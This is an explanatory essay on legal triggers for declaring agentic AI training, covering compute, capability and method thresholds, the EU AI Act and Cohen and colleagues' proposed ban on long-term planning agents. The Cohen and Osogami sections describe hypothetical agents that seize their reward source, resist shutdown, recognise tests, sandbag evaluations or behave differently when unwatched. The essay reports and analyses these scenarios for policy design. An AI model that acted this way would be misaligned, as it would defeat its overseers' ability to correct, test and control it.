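# Method-based and capability-based triggers for declaring agentic AI training

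## What a declaration duty needs, and what can set it off

A declaration duty is a legal or treaty obligation to tell an authority about the training of an AI model, or about the finished model. Some laws and proposals would apply such a duty to agentic training, in which a developer rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks by acting in an environment, for example with software tools. This training produces AI agents, which can work toward a goal for long stretches with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says agents are riskier than other AI systems because this autonomy gives people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

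Every declaration duty needs a trigger, the condition that makes it apply. A drafter can base the condition on how a developer trains a model (a method-based trigger), what the model can do (a capability-based trigger), or how much computation the training uses (a compute threshold). A hybrid trigger combines these. The choice matters because each kind of trigger fails in different ways, and a developer who would rather not declare will look for them.

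### How developers train a model to act

Developers train a general-purpose model in stages. The first is pre-training, in which the model processes an immense amount of text, images and other data, and developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. This usually takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own outputs and training makes similar outputs more or less likely depending on the reward they receive. It can also include distillation, where a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have used distillation to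 produce highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

Software repair shows what agentic training adds. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes training that started from an openly available model with 72 billion parameters (weights). Each exercise consisted of a written description of a bug, a sealed-off copy of the faulty program, and a set of tests that failed because of the bug. The model could issue commands to list, search and open files, replace lines of code, and run programs. After each command, it received the output and chose the next command based on everything so far. A "submit" command ended the attempt, and the computer then ran the tests. The model received a reward of 1 if they passed and 0 if they did not, with no reward for the steps in between.

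The model made ten attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compared each attempt with the other nine:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant)

Suppose three attempts out of ten succeed. The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. Training then raises the probability of the commands in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones. (Golubev and colleagues also penalized very long attempts, which this example ignores.) The procedure drops groups in which every attempt has the same reward, because they carry no information. No human shows the model which commands to use. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs, the model's success rate on the first try rose from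 11% to 39% over the whole training program. *SERA* (2026) explains that a repair counts on this benchmark only if the failing tests now pass and no test that passed before has broken.

Large developers run the same loop on a larger scale. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training steps of 1,568 tasks, each attempted sixteen times, for a total of about 25,000 attempts and roughly three billion tokens (fragments of text) per step. Reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million and raised that model's score on DeepSWE, another software benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi ran a stage it calls mid-training, on a mixture of data that included many records of agents at work, and then a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

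### Trigger and content

What triggers a declaration and what it must contain are separate decisions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the rule starts to apply, and what it then requires. Choosing a trigger means answering the third and fourth questions, and the content of the declaration is part of the fifth.

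US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until its revocation in 2025, separated the trigger for reporting from the content of the reports. Who had to report depended on an amount of computation. The reports covered planned training, the security of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

Separating what developers must declare from what triggers the duty makes the choice between method and capability somewhat less contentious, because a drafter who distrusts training methods as a trigger can still require developers to declare them. A developer may escape a method-based trigger by describing its training in different words, but if something else has already triggered the duty, the same wording gains no exemption and risks being a false statement to a regulator.

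### The possible triggers

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, sets out the main options for defining the most advanced AI systems in statute. It begins with technical inputs and characteristics: computation, the number of parameters, and the size and type of the training data. Lawmakers favor computation because it is a plain number. Training method fits under this heading, although the paper does not treat it separately. The nearest precedent it gives is based on training data. The executive order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

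A capability element sets a level of competence, either in one field or across many. It can name particular tests and scores, or it can describe the ability in general terms and leave the measuring to a regulator. A risk element is based on the harm a model might do. In principle, this lets the law exclude models that are capable but harmless, though risk is even harder to measure than capability.

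The paper also considers "epistemic" elements, which separate well-understood models from unfamiliar ones. American chemicals law takes this approach by treating any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list as new and requiring a license for it. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the regulated category once regulators understood it well enough. The last option is deployment context, such as the number or type of users. The Institute's paper says deployment context is unlikely to work alone. It is also a poor trigger for a duty to declare training, because most of the facts about deployment are known only after training ends.

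Revenue or spending could also trigger the duty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that regulators commonly use thresholds of revenue, spending or computing power because these proxies, though imperfect, are easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of ability.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A compute threshold is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training. One Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for risk because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage.

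*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* identifies the weakness of this reasoning, which is that compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is itself a proxy for risk. In Heim and Koessler's more detailed account, compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, all imperfectly. These imperfections compound, so in the simplest linear case, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 (an invented figure), compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5.

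Proxies can also become less reliable. Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Once legal duties depend on a number, developers have a reason to lower the number without lowering what it stands for. Capability triggers have the same problem, because a test score is only a measure of an ability and a developer can target the score.

A threshold can go stale even if every developer is honest. The clearest case so far is pre-training computation, an early favorite of regulators. Brundage and colleagues point out that it lost some of its meaning as reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use became more important. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures for this change. Until recently, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training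 as for post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training techniques made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be trained to the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to commercial pressure and doesn't mention regulation.

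### Four tests for a trigger

Heim and Koessler judge computation by a list of features that a regulatory metric ought to have. For declaration duties the list comes down to four questions:

- Can the developer know before training that the duty applies?
- Can an outsider verify it?
- Does the trigger track the danger?
- Does it survive technical change?

**Knowledge before training.** Developers can generally tell before training whether a trigger based on method or compute will apply. They can estimate compute from the model's design and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. The larger MiMo-V2.6 model has 42 billion active parameters, and Xiaomi pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Anyone with the training plan could have calculated in advance that this would take about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding mid-training and reinforcement learning.

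Agentic training also takes deliberate preparation. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on a model that operates computers, describes the need to scale up interactive environments, varied tasks and automatic evaluators along with the model. Golubev and colleagues filtered 21,336 programming tasks down to 7,249 and ran tests 50 times to remove tasks with inconsistent results. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that training the coding model Qwen3-Coder used 20,000 environments in parallel.

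Developers can forecast a model's capabilities before training, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. Measuring capabilities requires a model to test, though developers need not wait until the end of the project. Xiaomi tracked its models' scores throughout reinforcement learning, so a capability-based trigger could take effect partway through a run, but it could not give notice before the run began.

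Total compute is harder to establish when one company builds on another's model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* explains that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its agent Composer 2 on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor knew its own training method, but it would also have needed Moonshot's figures to calculate the total compute behind Composer 2.

Compute is also easier to verify than capability. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that these records could be used to calculate total operations. An inspector would not have to read the developer's code, although the industry still lacks a standard way of counting operations. Capability tests require access to the model, and two competent evaluators may disagree enough to place the same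 model on opposite sides of a threshold.

Method is probably the hardest to check from outside. The inspector has to see the training code, the data and the source of the reward, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The same article raises this problem for the biological-data threshold, where a regulator would have to establish how much of a model's training data was biological. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors should see training processes and records of how companies allocate computation, under confidentiality. They add that the strictest audits, which could rule out significant deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

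A capability-based trigger comes closest to measuring the dangers lawmakers fear. A compute-based trigger misses small specialized models such as MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours when researchers directed it toward toxicity. A method-based trigger has the opposite problem of covering too much. Golubev and colleagues' bug-repair experiment and Xiaomi's training are both fully agentic, but a regulator has far less reason to worry about the former, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model that repairs 39% of a set of known bugs. A trigger based only on technique would also bring in declarations from university laboratories. However, it would show whether a developer is training a model to act, which a FLOP count cannot.

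**Technical change.** A fixed compute threshold misses more capable models as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling the training budget every nine months. A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models, because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examined a threshold that moves, set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In its forecasts, the median number of models above that threshold stays at 14 to 16.

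Moving a compute threshold does not address abilities that come from outside the training run whose compute is counted. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute-threshold regimes it compared attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. It also cites four ways a developer can reach frontier ability while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

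In the 1990s, United States export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers caught up, the government repeatedly revised the threshold, and the metric eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. A capability-based definition should last longer, since an ability remains the same however a developer produces it, but the tests that measure it go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many common evaluations as outdated or contaminated by training data that contained the test questions. How long a method-based trigger lasts depends largely on its wording.

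### Relabeling and underperformance

The main objection to method-based triggers is that a developer can avoid them by renaming a training stage without changing what it does. Golubev and colleagues provide an innocent example. Before reinforcement learning, they had the model attempt each task ten times, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate those. They call this rejection fine-tuning, and its training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Yet the model acted in an environment, test results decided which actions it would learn from, and its score rose from 11% to 20%. Some fine-tuning of this type is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), meanwhile, describes "offline" reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed stock of past interactions and involves no live action.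 A rule limited to the words "reinforcement learning" would miss rejection fine-tuning and might include offline reinforcement learning. Defining the trigger by function would solve much of this problem, for example by covering any training that uses success at multi-step tasks to select or weight a model's actions. Such a rule does not clearly cover distillation, where the student model may never enter an environment but still picks up the teacher's skills.

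Capability-based triggers are vulnerable to underperformance on tests, often called sandbagging. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could choose convenient evaluations or design a model to do badly on them, and that a deceptive model could hold back on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also difficult because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw the ability out, a process called elicitation. Even without cheating, results depend on how the test is run. Golubev and colleagues' final model solved 39% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 58% when success on any of ten attempts counted. If a law had set its trigger at 50%, the number of attempts allowed would have decided whether the developer had to declare anything. Much of the original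 model's poor performance came from badly formatted commands, which are weak evidence of whether it could find the bug.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they recommend it as the first step in a sequence. In their view, a cheap, rough metric should trigger light duties such as notification, testing and risk assessment, while costly safeguards should depend on a better metric, such as a capability evaluation. Regulators and companies can afford these evaluations because the compute threshold has already filtered out the great majority of models. A developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be able to drop precautions taken in the meantime. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a simple count, 45 million monthly users, to decide which online platforms must assess systemic risks in detail.

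The structure of the argument has held up better than one of its premises. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024, but a year later Epoch AI reported that post-training computation was growing much faster than pre-training and would soon make up a large part of the total. Heim and Koessler had also suggested that regulators might lower a threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. Epoch AI attributes a saving of about tenfold to the new reasoning techniques, which would use up that entire allowance. Their practical objection to counting fine-tuning still has force, because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, and a new calculation for every version would burden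 all of them.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of pre-training for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training equips them to benefit from heavy computation at the time of use. This hybrid trigger includes a method condition, and a drafter could use agentic training as that condition. Relabeling its training would then help a developer avoid the duty only between the two thresholds, since above the higher one the duty applies whatever the developer calls its training.

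A first filter for a declaration duty does more harm if it is too narrow than if it is too wide. A narrow filter may keep a dangerous model from ever reaching the capability evaluation that was supposed to find it, while a wide one makes some developers file notices about harmless models.

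## The proposal to control long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments ban the most capable long-term planning agents and control the resources for building them. This goes much further than a duty to declare training, though reporting to a regulator would help enforce the ban. The proposal is a useful case for judging method-based triggers because whether a system counts as a long-term planning agent depends on what its developer designed it to do.

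### The definition

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the lead author, said on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024 that the central example in current research is reinforcement learning agents with long horizons.

The definition does not specify how long a "long" horizon is or how able the agent must be, so even a program that plans badly meets it. It also does not require any training. A search program that uses an existing model to compare plans seems to qualify even if nobody changes the model's weights. The definition covers harmless systems too. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents could in theory be "magnificent", but argues that nobody yet understands what those would look like or how to build them.

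Cohen found the chatbots of 2024 hard to classify. He counted them as reinforcement learners because developers had trained them with human feedback, but as weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. That description fits later models less well, since developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning.

### Why a reward-maximizer would remove human control

If developers give an advanced system the goal of maximizing its reward, and people can withhold the reward, the system gains by taking those people out of the loop. Cohen and colleagues make this argument about reinforcement learning agents and extend it to long-term planning agents in general. On the podcast, Cohen set out the assumptions behind it, which come from an earlier paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne:

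- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and so gathers information whenever the information is worth the cost.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the physical source of its reward would bring a high reward.
- Experiments with that source cost it little.
- Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

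Under these assumptions, the agent would probably discover that seizing the source of its reward yields more reward than doing its task. Once it has set the reward to the maximum, it can increase its expected total only by making an interruption less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent collects a reward of 1 each day until people stop it, and each day there is a 1% chance that they stop it before it collects. Its expected total is 99. Cutting the daily risk to 0.1% raises that total to 999, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to 9,999. The risk never reaches zero, so the agent can always gain by using more energy to protect itself.

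The long horizon matters because an agent that cares only about today's reward has little to gain from making that reward more certain. Cutting the risk of losing it from 1% to 0.1% would raise the agent's expected reward only from 0.99 to 0.999, which may not be worth the trouble. Cohen has proposed such an agent, called Boxed Myopic AI, which works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward from the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing that happens outside can add to that reward. Cohen thinks developers could build it, although its isolation would make it inconvenient for some commercial uses. It is still a reinforcement learner, so a rule that named only reinforcement learning would cover it.

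The assumption about the source of reward is the easiest to dispute. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and Cohen concedes that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why these people differ from the agents in his argument. A trained model might likewise keep the habits that earned it reward in training without pursuing reward itself. Cohen answers that an agent that considers different hypotheses about where reward comes from will probably earn more of it in a complicated world. If so, developers who want better performance have a reason to build agents that fit the assumption, though Cohen does not claim that his argument shows which agents people will build.

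### Why testing would not settle the matter

Cohen and colleagues think that if regulators let developers build such agents and then test whether they try to escape control, the tests are unlikely to uncover the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, the agent may take it and succeed. If the opportunity is fake, the test is informative only when the agent believes the opportunity is real. An agent that recognizes the test has reason to behave well, because it will be deployed only if it passes.

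Models already recognize some tests, and Cohen expects testing to fail abruptly. On the podcast he described a field that publishes hundreds of papers over several years showing that its tests work on the best agents of the day. Those results would not apply to the first agent able to see through the tests.

This reasoning concerns what an agent would choose to do, not what it can do. Testers can check whether an agent can break into computers by giving it a sealed network of dummy machines, so applying a capability-based trigger need not be dangerous. However, an agent that hides its intentions would also have a reason to underperform on such tests.

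### Deciding before the agent exists

If no test can show that an existing agent is safe, the decision has to be made before it is built. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and placing stringent controls on the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an agent of this type was safe.

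Cohen and colleagues combine these production controls with mandatory reporting to prevent unlawful development. To apply the ban, a regulator would need to know what goal the training rewards, over what horizon, and with what resources, so a report would have to include these details.

They also avoid relying on a test to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". A system counts as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. Osogami (2025) points out in *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* that the proposal sets no figure for these resources. On the podcast, Cohen said a regulator might arrive at one by listing the abilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimating the resources and training regime needed to produce them.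 He accepted FLOP as a crude measure of resources but was vague about the threshold, which he put at "10 to the 20 something" and then perhaps the thirties.

The resulting trigger is a hybrid that applies only if the system is a long-term planning agent and its training uses enough computation that nobody can rule out the dangerous abilities. Capability matters only in the estimate used to set the computation threshold. A developer can check both conditions before training, but the estimate will need revision as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler think this change may be gradual, which would give a regulator some time to adjust.

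Cohen admits that the rule would stop some harmless projects and doubts that anyone can yet define its scope tightly. The loss of harmless projects may explain why the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers, quotes the proposed ban but advises only great caution in building agents. Bengio and Cohen, who both co-wrote the proposal, have since turned to an alternative technology. With colleagues, they argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own, is a safer path than generalist agents.

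### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in one equation

A law based on this proposal would have to define which training it covers. The obvious way is to list techniques, with reinforcement learning first, but a few lines of algebra show that a listed technique can be relabeled as an unlisted one.

Let τ stand for one complete attempt at a task, and π(τ) for the probability that the model produces it with its present weights. The reward R(τ) is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model's success rate, ρ, is the average reward:

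ρ = E[R] = Σ π(τ) R(τ)

Reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction that raises ρ fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇. Because ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇ρ = Σ R(τ) ∇π(τ) = E[R ∇log π]

Failed attempts have R = 0 and drop out. The average over all attempts is therefore the share that succeed multiplied by the average over the successes alone:

E[R ∇log π] = ρ × E[∇log π | R = 1]

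Ordinary fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of a set of examples. If the examples are the model's own successful attempts, the gradient at the current weights is E[∇log π | R = 1], which is the reinforcement learning gradient without the factor ρ.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a general form of this identity. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives the version for a finite sample, where the factor is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If three attempts out of ten succeed, the reinforcement learning step has the same direction as the fine-tuning step and is 0.3 times as long. A developer who multiplied the reinforcement learning step size by 10/3 would get the same new weights as with fine-tuning.

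The two procedures match exactly for one step on fresh attempts. They can diverge once that step has changed the model, because basic reinforcement learning collects new attempts from the changed model, while fine-tuning may continue with the old ones. Many methods also use failed attempts. Golubev and colleagues' bug-repair training gave these a negative weight, but their rejection fine-tuning did not. Even so, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that GRPO, a group-comparison method widely used for language models, reduces to weighted supervised learning on successes and failures when an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. The derivation leaves out two devices that limit how much the model changes in one step.

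Technique names do not follow these differences. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) places supervised fine-tuning, rejection fine-tuning, GRPO and several others in a single family, whose members differ in their data source, their reward and the weight they give each example. One member, "online" rejection fine-tuning, keeps drawing attempts from the current model, as reinforcement learning does. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as fine-tuning on data that a language model generates, which may be filtered first. If a statute listed "reinforcement learning", a court would have to decide whether the term covered any of these methods, and engineers could give honest evidence on both sides.

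A drafter who defines reinforcement learning by its mathematics would also cover ordinary fine-tuning on an expert's demonstrations. *GFT* (2026) shows that such fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 when the model's output exactly matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, with a correction for how rarely the model would produce the match. Teaching a model to copy a set of sample letters would therefore count as reinforcement learning.

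### Describing what the training does

A functional description avoids both problems. It applies when a developer updates a model's weights according to success at multi-step tasks. This includes fine-tuning on a model's own successes but not training it to copy example letters, where nothing measures success at a task. The comparison in *DeepSeekMath* also suggests that when a developer's terms are unfamiliar, a regulator should ask who or what produced the attempts, what scored them, and how the scores affected the weights.

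Both "success" and "multi-step" need definitions. Success has to include partial scores and verdicts from human or automatic judges, or the description would cover only pass-or-fail tests. "Step" is harder to define. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) follows the usual mathematics of language models and treats each choice of the next token as an action. By that count, a model that answers an arithmetic question in two sentences has completed a multi-step task. A definition aimed at agents should count only steps that affect something outside the model, such as running a command or sending a message.

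Even with careful wording, the description may miss agents made capable by distillation. It also does not cover a model that learns multi-step work from records of human experts, or a planning program that searches for good actions without changing any weights. Cohen and colleagues' definition would probably cover the planning program, since it applies to algorithms that produce plans whether or not they learn.

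Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. On the podcast he argued that such a system may need more than human understanding to predict what a person will do, but will still choose actions only about as well as the person would. The exemption has to depend on the source of the examples rather than the word "imitation" because, as the derivation shows, a model that imitates its own successes is doing reinforcement learning. The exemption also cannot be permanent, because Cohen thinks that retraining an imitator toward another goal might bring out abilities it had not used while imitating.

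The description covers many systems that nobody needs to worry about, including chess programs, warehouse robots and Cohen's own boxed agent. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a way to rank such cases. The commenter expects training to be more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, the tighter the feedback between system and world, and the more of the world lies between the model and the result. Training a system over several years on a company's share price would rank near the top, and a chess program near the bottom. The ranking is sensible but lacks the cutoff that a statute would need. The simplest way to exclude small cases is a compute floor like the one implicit in Cohen and colleagues' resource test. Covering some remaining harmless systems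 matters less under a duty to declare than under a ban, which would force the maker of a warehouse robot to give up its product.

### Osogami's limit on autonomous actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, finds the case against building long-term planning agents compelling but objects to using training compute to identify the dangerous ones. A compute threshold relies on new models being similar to earlier ones. If experience shows that models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP carry very low risk, a regulator may infer that models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP carry acceptably low risk. This inference is reasonable while models share a design and differ mainly in size, but it fails when much of an agent's ability comes from computation at the time of use, as when it searches through many possible sequences of moves before acting.

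Osogami thinks counting computation at the time of use would not solve the problem. Researchers know less about how ability grows with this computation, and the relationship varies with the search method, the task and the model. Several operators may run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous solution. An agent can also store results and reuse them later, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. If an agent retrains itself on the solutions it finds, it will later reach them with hardly any computation.

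Osogami would instead regulate the sequence of actions that an agent takes on its own, however its developer built it. An action is an operation that affects the environment, such as a call to an outside program, so private reasoning does not count. In the simplest version, if experience shows that any sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk, the regulator allows sequences of T. After T actions the agent must stop or consult a person, whose intervention starts a new sequence. When several agents cooperate, the limit applies to the combined network of their actions. Osogami considers it impossible to observe the state of the world in open-ended settings, but the regulator can apply these limits without doing so. Developers choose which actions an agent can take, and those actions are easy to record.

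The scheme assumes that no single action can cause a catastrophe, so developers would have to exclude actions such as launching a nuclear weapon. Osogami calls the limit a baseline for further research and lists unsolved problems, including what counts as one action, how to make an agent stop at the limit, and how to handle agents that cooperate by chance. The limit is meant to be extended slowly.

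A deeper problem is that the evidence for each extension comes from observing agents' behavior. Osogami notes that an agent might act harmlessly until a set date, or misbehave only when its supervisors are not looking. Harmless behavior over 999 actions would then be weak evidence about the thousandth. Cohen and colleagues raise this objection to testing, and Osogami's limit lowers the stakes of each trial but does not remove the objection.

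A simpler weakness of the limit as a trigger for declaring training is that it measures operation. The same weights can run for ten actions under one customer and ten thousand under another, and the developer may not know which when training begins. A regulator that waited for the longer run would learn about the training only after it had ended. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. This plan would face a similar delay because agency can't be measured until there is an agent.

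A drafter could adapt Osogami's idea by counting the actions an agent may take in each training attempt. Developers generally fix that number in advance, and it would help specify the "long" horizon that Cohen and colleagues leave undefined. But an agent trained on short tasks may later complete longer ones, and the count would again depend on how the developer trained the agent, a dependence Osogami set out to avoid.

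## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is a European Union regulation that entered into force in August 2024. Its drafters had to choose between method and capability twice. The first choice was how to define artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, defined it with a list of techniques, but the final text dropped the list. The drafters later added duties for developers of the most advanced models, which they chose to identify by a capability test backed by a compute threshold.

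### The list of techniques and its removal

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that was developed with one or more of the techniques in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Annex I listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods." Article 4 would have let the Commission update the list as technology changed.

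The proposed law would therefore have applied only to systems built with certain techniques. Most of its duties also depended on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants.

The list drew criticism mainly for its breadth. Ordinary software often uses statistics and optimization, so a lender's old credit formula or a delivery company's route planner could have counted as AI. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and civic groups, argued in September 2021 that the annex included some techniques that AI scientists did not regard as AI and omitted important ones. It recommended deleting the annex. The Council, which represents national governments, deleted it in its position of December 2022 but kept a reference to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself. The European Parliament's position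 of June 2023 named no techniques.

Article 3(1) of the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some autonomy and that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. Machine learning and logic-based approaches now appear only in Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, as examples of techniques that allow this inference.

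This history is better evidence about overbroad lists than about relabeling, because a developer could hardly have described a training method in terms that fell outside "search and optimization." The functional definition has an unclear boundary, and the Commission issued separate guidelines on it in February 2025. These exclude, for example, a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with fixed rules. Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planning agent would probably include that program.

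### High-impact capabilities

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The final Act has a separate chapter on them and places extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk." A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The extra duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure.

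A model must first count as general-purpose, which depends on how wide a range of tasks it can perform competently. The Act's definition mentions self-supervised training as a typical case, and Recital 97 lists reinforcement learning among the usual methods, but neither requires a particular technique. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working criterion that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Depending on its abilities, a model can meet the criterion without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP solely to play chess or video games is not general-purpose,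 so a narrow game-playing agent falls outside these rules even if its developer trained it entirely by reinforcement learning.

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission treats the level of the most advanced models as changing over time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify a few years later.

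Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the developer shows otherwise. Capability remains the legal test, and compute is evidence of it.

The duty to notify covers fewer models than the legal test for systemic risk. According to the Commission, a provider currently has to notify it only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a developer trained a model on 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and it matched the best in the world, the model would immediately belong in the systemic-risk class. The developer would have to evaluate it and reduce its risks, but would not have to notify the Commission.

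### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider should notify the Commission at that stage. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists.

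In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) suggested three notices: one three or four weeks before training, another when training is complete and a third when the model is final. They noted that the first would be of limited use for assessing risk because no trained model would exist yet. The Commission settled on a notice that requires even less information. It must contain the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at the estimate, but it doesn't have to mention whether the provider will train the model to act as an agent.

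A provider can attach arguments that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The natural argument is that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission expects providers to support this with actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises them to include information such as the training techniques, expected tool use and the length of text the model can handle. Training method can therefore be evidence in a dispute over capability. Safety measures do not help a provider avoid classification, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage a risk that the model still has.

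The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers these arguments and end if it accepts them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A provider that wins an exemption for a modest chatbot and then decides to put it through months of agentic training would probably have to notify the Commission again, even though agentic training is not itself a trigger.

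### Designation under Annex XIII

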